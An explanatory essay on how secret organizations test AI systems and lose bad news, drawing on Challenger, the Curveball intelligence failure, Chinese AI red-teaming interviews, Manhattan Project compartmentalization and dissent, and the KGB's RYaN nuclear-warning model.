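# How secret organizations test the AI systems they build

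## How AI is tested when the work is classified

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intercepted messages, find vehicles in drone footage, rank people as possible targets and, more recently, search and summarize documents. They build some of these systems and buy others from contractors. Before anyone relies on such a system, someone has to find out how often it is wrong. Open research gets help with this from outsiders who rerun the tests, rivals who publish better scores, and users who complain in public. When the work is secret, only people with permission to know about it can help.

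A secret organization here means any body that builds, buys or tests AI systems under state classification, the legal marking of information as secret. These include intelligence agencies, defence ministries, armed forces, nuclear weapons laboratories and their contractors. A commercial AI company doesn't qualify just by keeping its unreleased models private, but any work it does on a classified contract is included.

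Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work* argues that secrecy runs through all work organizations, from guarding knowledge against competitors to confidential gossip. But a company's confidentiality rests mainly on contracts and trade-secret law. The company can drop it whenever it likes, and a court or regulator can often force it to hand over documents. Only authorized officials can declassify material, and in a lawsuit the US government can ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. An engineer who thinks an employer rigged a test risks their career by going to a journalist, and also risks prison if they disclose classified results.

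### Classification, need-to-know and compartments

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification in the United States. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The order forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. The people who apply that rule are often colleagues of those whom disclosure would embarrass.

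People with a clearance may see only the secrets their own task requires, a rule called need-to-know. Officials restrict the most sensitive work further by placing it in a compartment, a set of information with its own access list. The US military calls programmes it runs this way special access programmes. Some are "unacknowledged", meaning that the government does not admit they exist.

These restrictions limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but they also make testing harder. A specialist in image recognition may hold a Top Secret clearance and still not be allowed to examine a failing system of that kind two doors away. The specialist and the system's team may not even know about each other, in which case nobody would ask for the exception that would let them work together.

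### From the builders to the users

When the US military buys an image-recognition tool, for example, the team that manages the purchase, called the programme office, writes the requirements and signs the contract. The contractor trains a model on some labelled images and tests it on others, comparing its answers with the labels. Testers treat these labels as the ground truth, or correct answers, though on secret subjects they are sometimes an analyst's best guess. This is developmental testing, which the builders, or government testers working alongside them, do to improve the system.

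The next stage is operational testing, in which soldiers or analysts use the tool in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. A test organization separate from the programme office judges whether the tool helps them. For major weapons, federal law largely bars the contractor's staff from this stage.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can alter the output, and behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which testers cannot interpret. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a system will work well in another. Developers also change the systems quickly, so test results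 may describe a version that is no longer in use.

The guidebook's remedy is to involve testers from the start of development. A committee that reviewed Air Force practice went further in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), concluding that AI needs "radically deeper" continuous integration among designers, testers and users than older systems did. Compartments make that integration harder, because each additional participant needs a clearance, a reason for access and a place on the access list. The committee also found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department, and that the Pentagon's general instruction on testing did not discuss AI.

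Testers may also use a red team, a group that attacks a system, plan or conclusion to find its faults. Secret organizations used red teams long before AI companies did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, to the teams that the National Security Agency (NSA) used to test classified systems in the 1980s. The paper criticizes AI developers for narrowing red teaming to finding flaws in finished models, when its original purpose was to challenge the assumptions behind a project before anyone built it.

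Several bodies can check the result, with decreasing closeness to the work:

- **The programme office** sees the most and has the least independence, because its managers answer for cost and schedule.
- **DOT&E**, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing independently of the programmes. Congress created it in 1983. Its director must approve the operational test plans of major programmes and report on the results before full production, although the Secretary of Defense cut its staff by about half in 2025.
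- **Inspectors general** audit a government body from inside it and take complaints from its staff. The Secretary of Defense can halt some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must hear of it.
- **The Government Accountability Office (GAO)** audits programmes for Congress. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.
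- **The congressional committees** on the armed services, intelligence and appropriations control the money. For the most closely held special access programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee.

The list of overseers is mostly thorough for a fighter aircraft, but software can fall outside it. The National Academies committee noted that the Pentagon does not treat programmes on its fast track for software as major defence acquisitions, which face the strictest legal requirements for testing. The CIA buys outside the military system altogether. Every overseer on the list also depends on people closer to the work to report problems.

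### Why bad news stops

The best-known explanation of why people fail to mention a problem comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Her explanation does not involve classification. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing in hot gas. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, recounts that they advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

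Vaughan concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct", although the official inquiry had given the impression that managers broke rules to keep to a timetable. For years engineers had found damaged O-rings on boosters that came back from successful flights. Each time they analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In a passage that Times Higher Education quotes, she writes that engineers and managers together developed a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

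Her other idea, structural secrecy, matters even more for classified work. It means that an organization's own divisions keep knowledge of danger from the people who make decisions, without anyone intending it. Specialists know things that people in neighbouring units cannot interpret, and each layer of management shortens the report before passing it up. By the time a worry reaches the top, it has been reduced to a line on a chart. This happened at NASA on a civilian programme run in public view. So when a classified project fails because one office did not know what another knew, classification is not necessarily to blame. There may already have been a practical barrier between the offices before compartments added a legal one.

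Few people have been in a position to study whether the legal barrier makes things much worse. One is the anthropologist Rob Johnston, who took up a research fellowship at the CIA four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Over two years he interviewed 489 people, watched analysts work, joined in some of that work and ran focus groups. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published his results as *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005). Johnston checked what people told him against what he saw them do. He admitted that he had grown fond of the analysts and that the attacks had left him no normal period for comparison. Security also kept him from taping anything, so his evidence is written notes that outsiders cannot inspect.

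Johnston found at least 160 analytic methods in use and no body of research on which worked best for what. Analysts starting on a question usually read what their agency had already published about it, then discussed their answer with colleagues and superiors, who had often written those earlier publications. Gregory Treverton writes in his foreword to Johnston's book that this biased analysts toward confirming earlier views. Improving analysis systematically would have required opening sources and methods to scrutiny across agencies, even if only by insiders, which went against the habit of compartmentalization.

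Johnston makes the point more generally in his finding on "secrecy versus efficacy". Under perfect secrecy, only one person would have the information, and that person would lose to adversaries who could pool theirs. Perfect openness would give nobody an advantage and would let adversaries change their behaviour once they knew who was watching. Johnston drew two curves, in which analysis becomes less effective as secrecy increases and counterintelligence (stopping enemy spies) becomes more effective. He placed the best compromise where the curves meet, and thought the agencies had gone past it toward secrecy.

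This is a sketch, and he presented it as one, with a call for controlled experiments. Even so, it has a flaw, because the point where the two curves cross is not necessarily the best level of secrecy. If both kinds of effectiveness count equally, the best level is where a little more secrecy would weaken analysis by exactly as much as it improved protection, and that can be well to either side of the crossing. The flaw does not affect the plainer claim that secrecy reduces accuracy and that agencies have many officials whose job is to argue for secrecy and few whose job is to argue against it.

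Johnston thought people in other professions kept silent too. In earlier research on surgeons, he had found that junior staff were unwilling to speak up when a senior surgeon was about to make an error. Astronauts had a similar taboo on criticism.

### Curveball

The case of the Iraqi informant codenamed "Curveball" shows both kinds of barrier. Like users of any opaque system, the agencies had to decide how far to trust an output they could not check. Curveball, a chemical engineer, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but they passed their notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's branch for human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

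Officials there saw their service's role as passing on reports and left it to analysts to decide whether he was truthful. The analysts could judge only whether his story was detailed, technically sound and consistent with their other beliefs, and it was. In October 2002 the agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the information about mobile plants to multiple sources. The other three sources had supplied one report each. Defense HUMINT had already declared one of them a fabricator but had forgotten to recall his report, which came back into use.

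Many people doubted Curveball. A Pentagon official on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a CIA division chief had lunch with a German intelligence representative. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball crazy and perhaps a fabricator, and said the German service would deny this if asked.

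The division chief passed the remark along and thought little more of it because he assumed the case rested on other sources too. Some of his superiors later said they had assumed the same. Other officials knew how much depended on Curveball but said they had never heard of the doubts.

The two sides met on 19 December 2002. One of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody had properly vetted the man, and a CIA weapons analyst argued that his information was sound. The aide who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case, and his written summary played down the doubts. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, CIA officers were in an uproar over the material in the last days of January 2003, but the State Department staff preparing Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations did not know this.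 Powell gave the speech on 5 February and included the claim about the mobile plants. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director and then, the night before the speech, its director, George Tenet. The deputy remembers no such warning, and Tenet denies that the subject came up.

CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain why a six-foot wall blocked the route his trucks supposedly took. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but analysts had attributed it to Iraqi deception. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004. An analyst had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was lying. By the analyst's own account, his office director had "read the riot act" to him. His managers later asked him to leave the unit.

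Classification did some of this damage. It let the Germans control access to Curveball, it hid from readers that "multiple sources" meant roughly one, and the CIA did not share its warnings about his conduct with analysts at other agencies. But everyone in the room on 19 December had the necessary clearances, and there rank, a shared belief about Iraq and the approach of war settled the matter. In a CIA survey of April 2004, 17 percent of analysts in the weapons unit, which had got Curveball wrong, said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent of the agency's analysts as a whole.

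### Red teams without the stamps

If status and deadlines can silence people who hold every clearance, they can probably also silence people in organizations with much less classified work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-team work on generative AI, which produces text and images. All worked in China, most for technology companies or universities and a few on government projects. Eleven said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when any serious finding meant expensive rework.

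Some testers faced blunt pressure. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders had better win. Another team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, after which furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Other limits on testing were more routine and perhaps more common, such as a list of four or five thousand banned terms that defined in advance what counted as harm. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

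The study had seventeen participants, more than half with under a year's experience, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Companies in China also work under a censorship regime that companies elsewhere do not, and the study has no group of classified projects to compare them with. Still, it gives reason not to assume that secrecy is the cause when a manager in an intelligence agency buries a bad result, since the manager may be doing what managers do elsewhere.

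Secret organizations are under unusually strong mission pressure, the demand to deliver quickly because people believe delay endangers the country or the troops. A tester who wants to delay a release will find it much harder to argue with an officer who points to casualties than with a product manager who points to lost sales.

### Five questions

An organization's evaluation culture is the set of habits that decide what it tests, who scores the test, who hears bad results and what happens to those who report them. Five questions bring it out in any particular case:

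1. **Who set the test and who scored it?** For Curveball, the analysts who had built the case on his reports were also the main judges of whether they were credible.
2. **What ground truth was there?** Some systems meet reality every day. Others predict events that have never happened, and a score for those may measure only agreement with the people who wrote the answers.
3. **Who could see the result?** This includes people who had the right to see it and did not know it existed.
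4. **What happened to those who objected?** A formal right to complain to an inspector general is worth less if everyone remembers how the last complainant fared.
5. **What did secrecy itself contribute, beyond the faults of any large organization?** NASA and the Chinese red teams are reminders of how much can go wrong without it.

The fifth is the hardest, partly because evidence about secret work reaches the public through leaks, scandals and declassification, which all reveal failures more often than successes. For example, a war fought over weapons that did not exist leads to an inquiry with the power to read classified files, while no one opens an inquiry into a classifier that works.

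Uneven disclosure can make classified programmes look much less successful than they are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 programmes fail badly, and half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes eventually become public. Outsiders will see 50 failures and 45 successes, and conclude that more than half of classified programmes fail when the true figure is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but nobody outside has the real ones. Johnston, who had far better access than most, guessed in the Center for the Study of Intelligence book that error rates in intelligence were probably similar to those in other complex fields, such as financial market analysis. In a later interview with Statecraft, he doubted that as much was wrong with American analysis as before.

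Other biases work in the opposite direction. Agencies can declassify successes when their budgets are being decided, and a system that nobody checked against the truth will never appear on a list of failures. An outsider can't calculate how much these biases offset the first one. Known cases can still show, sometimes in great detail, how a warning got lost and whether a compartment or an ordinary manager blocked it, but not how often that happens.

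## The Manhattan Project: safety and dissent under compartmentalization

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret between 1942 and 1945, and people who now call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" hope to repeat its speed. The original project's managers had to decide whether new and dangerous machinery was safe, while most of the people working on it did not know what it was for.

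General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project and divided it among sites whose staff knew little about the work at the others. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied chain reactions. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind that can explode, from ordinary uranium. Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, designed the bomb.

### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

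Groves enforced need-to-know strictly across the project, mainly to limit leaks. Even small leaks worried him. In a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he warns that enemy intelligence services assemble published scraps. He also wrote in the memoir that the rule made people more productive by keeping them to their own task.

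The physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer recruited for Los Alamos objected to compartmentalization within the laboratory. Many had already done secret war research, and *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that the experience had convinced them of "the evils of obstructing the normal flow of information within a laboratory". A need-to-know policy depends on someone knowing in advance who will need which information, and at Los Alamos nobody could yet predict most of the problems.

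As a compromise, the army let scientists talk freely inside the laboratory, and in return they accepted a remote site, guards and censored mail. Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security as well as science, so that no officer would control what the scientists told one another. Everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly colloquium, and those who went regularly got a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's progress, though speakers sometimes left out numbers of military value. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium was the hardest channel of communication to justify on technical grounds, but say its real use was to maintain a sense of common responsibility.

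The same history has a better example of the value of free exchange. The laboratory had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal at another in a gun. For a different design, a uranium hydride bomb that was later abandoned, physicists were measuring how uranium-235 reacts with low-energy neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction. The results led theorists to expect that plutonium made in a reactor would contain a second form, plutonium-240, which might split spontaneously and set off the bomb too early. The first reactor plutonium arrived in the summer of 1944 and confirmed the fear. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun and reorganized itself around implosion, which squeezes the metal with explosives. Under strict compartments, the laboratory would still have tested the new plutonium and probably found the problem eventually, but because the results were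 shared, the theorists already knew what to look for.

Groves's rule still applied between sites. Named representatives of Los Alamos and Chicago could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties, but not the design of weapons or production reactors. They also could not compare the dates when bomb quantities of material would be needed and available. Oppenheimer's Governing Board complained that it could not schedule the work and that this "blind operation" would cause needless delay. It asked for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, and in November 1943 it got permission for Oppenheimer to visit.

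Junior workers inside Los Alamos didn't always benefit from the exception either. The physicist Richard Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who fed punched cards through IBM calculating machines. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a comic talk he gave three decades later, Feynman recalls that nobody had told the soldiers what the numbers meant, and that they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain, the soldiers invented better methods, worked nights without supervision and did nine problems in three months. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of openness, because Feynman had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the group learned to run several problems at once.

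### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, two or three neutrons usually fly out, and these can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of them escape and the reaction dies away. Above a certain quantity, called the critical mass, the reaction grows. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a solution of uranium in water can become critical with a small fraction of the uranium that a bomb needs. The radiation could kill people nearby, though there would be no bomb blast.

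Staff at Oak Ridge had not heard any of this. According to Feynman, the problem was discovered by accident. Los Alamos had been sending instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The army objected that Los Alamos information should stay at Los Alamos, then gave way. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes. They did not know it might explode until he asked about it.

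The army had thought about safety. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so they concluded that there was no danger. Nobody had told them that a chain reaction requires much less uranium-235 when the material is in water. Los Alamos had a small reactor, called the Water Boiler, that relied on this effect.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe quantities for solutions, and Feynman's did the same for dry powder. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead and found more problems than Segrè had. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room, but not the ones on the far side of the same wall, and neutrons can pass through walls. The simple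 remedies were to put cadmium in the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space out the boxes.

Then a colonel sent word that Feynman should give the staff the rules and leave out the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to if he ran into difficulty, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

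The dialogue rests on the memory of Feynman, who was a gifted storyteller. Hawkins and colleagues confirm that Los Alamos did safety calculations for the Oak Ridge plants, but credit them to groups under the physicist Edward Teller, the project's appointed consultant on the danger. The Nuclear Museum's biography of Feynman does say that he helped the engineers with safe storage. It is unclear how close anyone came to an accident. Oak Ridge had only tiny amounts of purified uranium when Segrè visited, so the danger was probably still some months away.

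An ordinary chemical company can also fail to warn its workers, but here withholding the physics was policy, and that policy nearly kept out the visitor who discovered the problem. Officials relaxed it because Oppenheimer had the standing to refuse responsibility, in writing or through a messenger. A shift foreman at Oak Ridge lacked that standing and would not have known there was a reason to refuse.

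### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The other large safety question stayed among the few people who could answer it. In 1942 Teller was working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat light elements until their nuclei fused. His first rough calculations indicated that the light elements in the earth's crust would ignite too. He had left out radiation, which drains energy from hot material faster as the temperature rises.

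Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, "didn't believe it from the first minute," as he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

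The physicists then checked the danger by assuming the worst. The easiest reaction to start was between nitrogen nuclei in the air. They assumed that each such reaction released the most energy it could and that reactions happened as often as theory allowed, then compared the energy gained with the energy lost. Hawkins and colleagues report that at a temperature of three million electronvolts, more than a hundred times hotter than the physicists expected a fission bomb to be, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. The physicists had to rely on worst-case assumptions because, according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would react.

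On 16 July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. James Conant, Groves's scientific adviser, had expected a quick flash, but the light lasted so long that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had caught fire.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the fullest analysis, a secret report numbered LA-602, a year after the test. In the abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, they concluded that no self-propagating reaction was "likely to be started" at any temperature, because losses to radiation always exceeded the gains. They were disquieted that the ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above ten million electronvolts. Only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could produce such heat, and even then electrons would lose further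 energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. The paper called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

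The government kept LA-602 secret until the 1970s (1973 according to Nautilus, 1979 according to Physics Today). By then outsiders could debate the question publicly. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes how a critic named Dudley revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe and others replied, and Dudley accepted some of their criticisms and proposed new scenarios, but the wartime conclusion stood.

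The project reached the right answer despite its secrecy. It happened to employ some of the people best qualified to check Teller's calculations, and they could talk to each other. But everyone who judged the risk was also working to build the bomb, and they accepted that risk on behalf of a public that did not know about it.

### The dissent of 1945

Technical criticism could reach senior physicists quickly at Los Alamos. Niels Bohr, the most revered physicist there, sought out Feynman for an early-morning argument because Feynman was the only one who would tell him an idea was crazy. Objections to using the bomb, however, had to go up through the chain of command.

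Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945. In Chicago, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven that included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard. In their report of 11 June, they warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and urged a demonstration on uninhabited land first. Franck and Compton took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Officials told them that Stimson was away, so they left it with his staff, along with a note in which Compton wrote that the report ignored the lives that might be lost in a longer war. It is not clear that Stimson ever read the report. According to the CERN Courier, the government classified it top secret, and Compton and Oppenheimer, both senior advisers, recommended immediate military use of the bomb.

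Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, then asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even if Japan refused, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated the day after the Trinity test. The signers included the laboratory's assistant director, Walter Bartky, the physicist Eugene Wigner, eleven people with "junior" in their job titles and two soldiers.

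Szilard had sent an earlier version of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he pointed out that people blamed Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse for staying silent. The freedom that Oppenheimer had won for his staff did not extend to circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

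On 12 July the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. Compton and Daniels published the results in 1948:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 |
| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Demonstrate it in the United States before Japanese observers, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 |
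| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 |
| Keep it secret and do not use it | 3 |

Only 23 respondents wanted to go straight to full military use. But the most popular option left it unclear whether a "military demonstration" meant bombing an empty bay or a city, so both sides could cite the result as support.

Compton sent the poll and the petition together to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who passed them to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held the petition until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as "Secret". The petition did not reach Stimson or Truman.

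Groves was also looking for a way to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* describes his letter to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, asking about Cherwell's 1943 meeting with Szilard. Groves hoped that Szilard had disclosed something secret. Gene Dannen, who published the text of the Szilard petition with notes on its signers, found two later lists in the same archive file. They sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date a person left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

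Secrecy stopped the petition, but it probably did not decide whether the United States used the bomb. On 25 July, while the petition was still on its way to Groves, the army ordered its air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Even without obstruction, there would have been only roughly a week for the petition to change the plan. Powerful people had also already heard its main argument. In late May, Szilard had made his case in person to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who rejected it. Everyone who heard such arguments was under pressure to complete the mission. At Los Alamos, Hawkins and colleagues write, "every month's delay had to be counted as a loss to the war".

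Classification had more effect on who could take part. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most of them could not object to the bomb because they did not know they were helping to build one. Newspapers and Congress could not debate the question publicly, and dissenters could not seek outside allies without breaking the law. It is impossible to know whether a public argument in the spring would have changed anything, but a private one in July had very little chance of doing so.

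### The security gained

The bomb worked on its first full test, 28 months after Oppenheimer arrived in New Mexico, which shows that a compartmentalized project can succeed. The success is weaker evidence that compartmentalization helped, because Groves relaxed it at the laboratory that designed the bomb. The later weapons laboratories largely kept this looser arrangement.

Surprise was a military advantage. As far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan also failed to learn the project's main secrets. Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, but Groves could not have known that at the start.

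The Soviet Union did learn the project's secrets, but the project's internal history, written in 1944, stated that prompt investigation had prevented the loss of any substantial information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) quotes this claim from a page that officials had overlooked when they declassified the rest. The security staff were judging their own work and could count only the attempts they had detected.

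Klaus Fuchs, a theorist in the British group at Los Alamos, was one of the spies they missed. He drove secrets to Santa Fe, and confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Fuchs could attend the colloquium, so free discussion may have made his reports more complete. But he worked on the theory of the bomb and would have known a great deal under any rule that let him do his job. Compartments did more to limit David Greenglass, an army machinist and another Soviet source, who could pass on only crude sketches of parts he had seen.

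## The KGB's computer model for predicting a nuclear attack

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, told its officers abroad to look for evidence that the United States had decided to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The United States had made no such decision. The KGB called this effort Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It also had a computer model that its analysts hoped would show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States to strike. Most AI systems now learn from examples, but this model could not, because no such attack had ever happened.

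### Soviet power as a percentage

Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released it in 2015, with many passages missing, after a 12-year fight by the National Security Archive. The board's sources on the model are still secret, and the board never saw the model's individual data items.

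In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. Its computer model went into service in 1979. Military and economic specialists based it on 40,000 weighted items, reportedly covering the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

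The program reduced all this to one number. Its designers set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and measured Soviet power against it. They considered 60 safe and 70 desirable. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military chiefs would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45.

Because American power always counted as 100, the Soviet score could fall without any Soviet decline. For example, if American power grew by a fifth while Soviet power stayed the same, a Soviet score of 54 would drop to 45.

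The model may have been right that the Soviet Union was vulnerable. American analysts later ran simulations that approximated it, and the advisory board concluded that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. But the KGB's analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it had decisive superiority, and the model could not test that assumption. The United States had not attacked while it was the only nuclear power, until 1949, although it had few bombs then. The factors that decided a long war dependent on tanks and factories are also a poor guide to which country would start a nuclear war.

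### Signs that Moscow asked for

KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, announced the collection effort at a KGB conference in May 1981. He wanted the first instructions ready by that November. The KGB institute writing them asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers abroad blamed the deadline for badly thought-out requirements.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London office a "permanent operational assignment" with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to look for evacuation sites, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, as well as the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks even if they found nothing.

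Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published these instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. They reproduced only the first page of the original, but *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, cites supporting evidence in KGB annual reports and in Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German files.

The KGB shared its catalogue *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) with the Stasi, East Germany's security service. It lists some signs that would have mattered, such as crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage. It also lists a crowded White House car park, officials all leaving a dinner at once, former presidents arriving in Washington, and government staff working on Sundays. A budget crisis or a state funeral could produce several of these latter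 signs together.

According to the advisory board, none of the London officers who worked mainly on RYaN believed an attack was near. Two of them told their chief Moscow was mistaken. The officers suspected their office was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. The board mentions no punishment for the two who complained, but Moscow's demands continued.

KGB officers abroad sent what they could find. One reported a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow praised as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London office sent a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Field reports usually left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell that this one came from a newspaper. Gordievsky called the result "a vicious circle of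 intelligence collection and assessment". Officers had to report alarming information whether or not they believed it, and Moscow became alarmed and asked for more.

Secrecy made the circle harder to break. Markus Wolf ran foreign intelligence for East Germany's Stasi. His *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records that the KGB gave its field units tasks derived from the list of signs but not the list itself, partly to keep it secret. Headquarters also planned to remove anything that could identify a source before reports reached the new RYaN analysts. These precautions against leaks were sensible, but they meant that an officer could not see how a report would count, and an analyst might not notice that three reports rested on one newspaper, a problem that recurred with Curveball.

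American secrecy may also have contributed. The FBI told the board that in some double-agent operations, US agencies had given the Soviets material that could have looked like evidence of American plans to strike first.

### Why nobody could test the warning

The board writes that stories like the one about blood donors entered the RYaN database, but it does not explain how a blood drive would change a measure of Soviet strength. The score and the checklist of signs may have been separate systems. No one could have validated a warning based on either, and the collection loop made the checklist worse.

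Suppose an officer reports only what looks odd. With invented numbers, the officer would report a blood drive in 6 of every 100 peaceful two-week periods and in 60 of every 100 two-week periods before an attack. Moscow then asks for reports of blood drives and praises the officers who send them, so the officer starts reporting nearly every blood drive.

| The officer reports | Reports per 100 peaceful fortnights | Reports per 100 fortnights before an attack | Effect of one report on the odds of attack |
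|---|---|---|---|
| Only what looks odd | 6 | 60 | Multiplies them by 10 |
| Whatever Moscow asks for | 90 | 95 | Multiplies them by about 1.06 |

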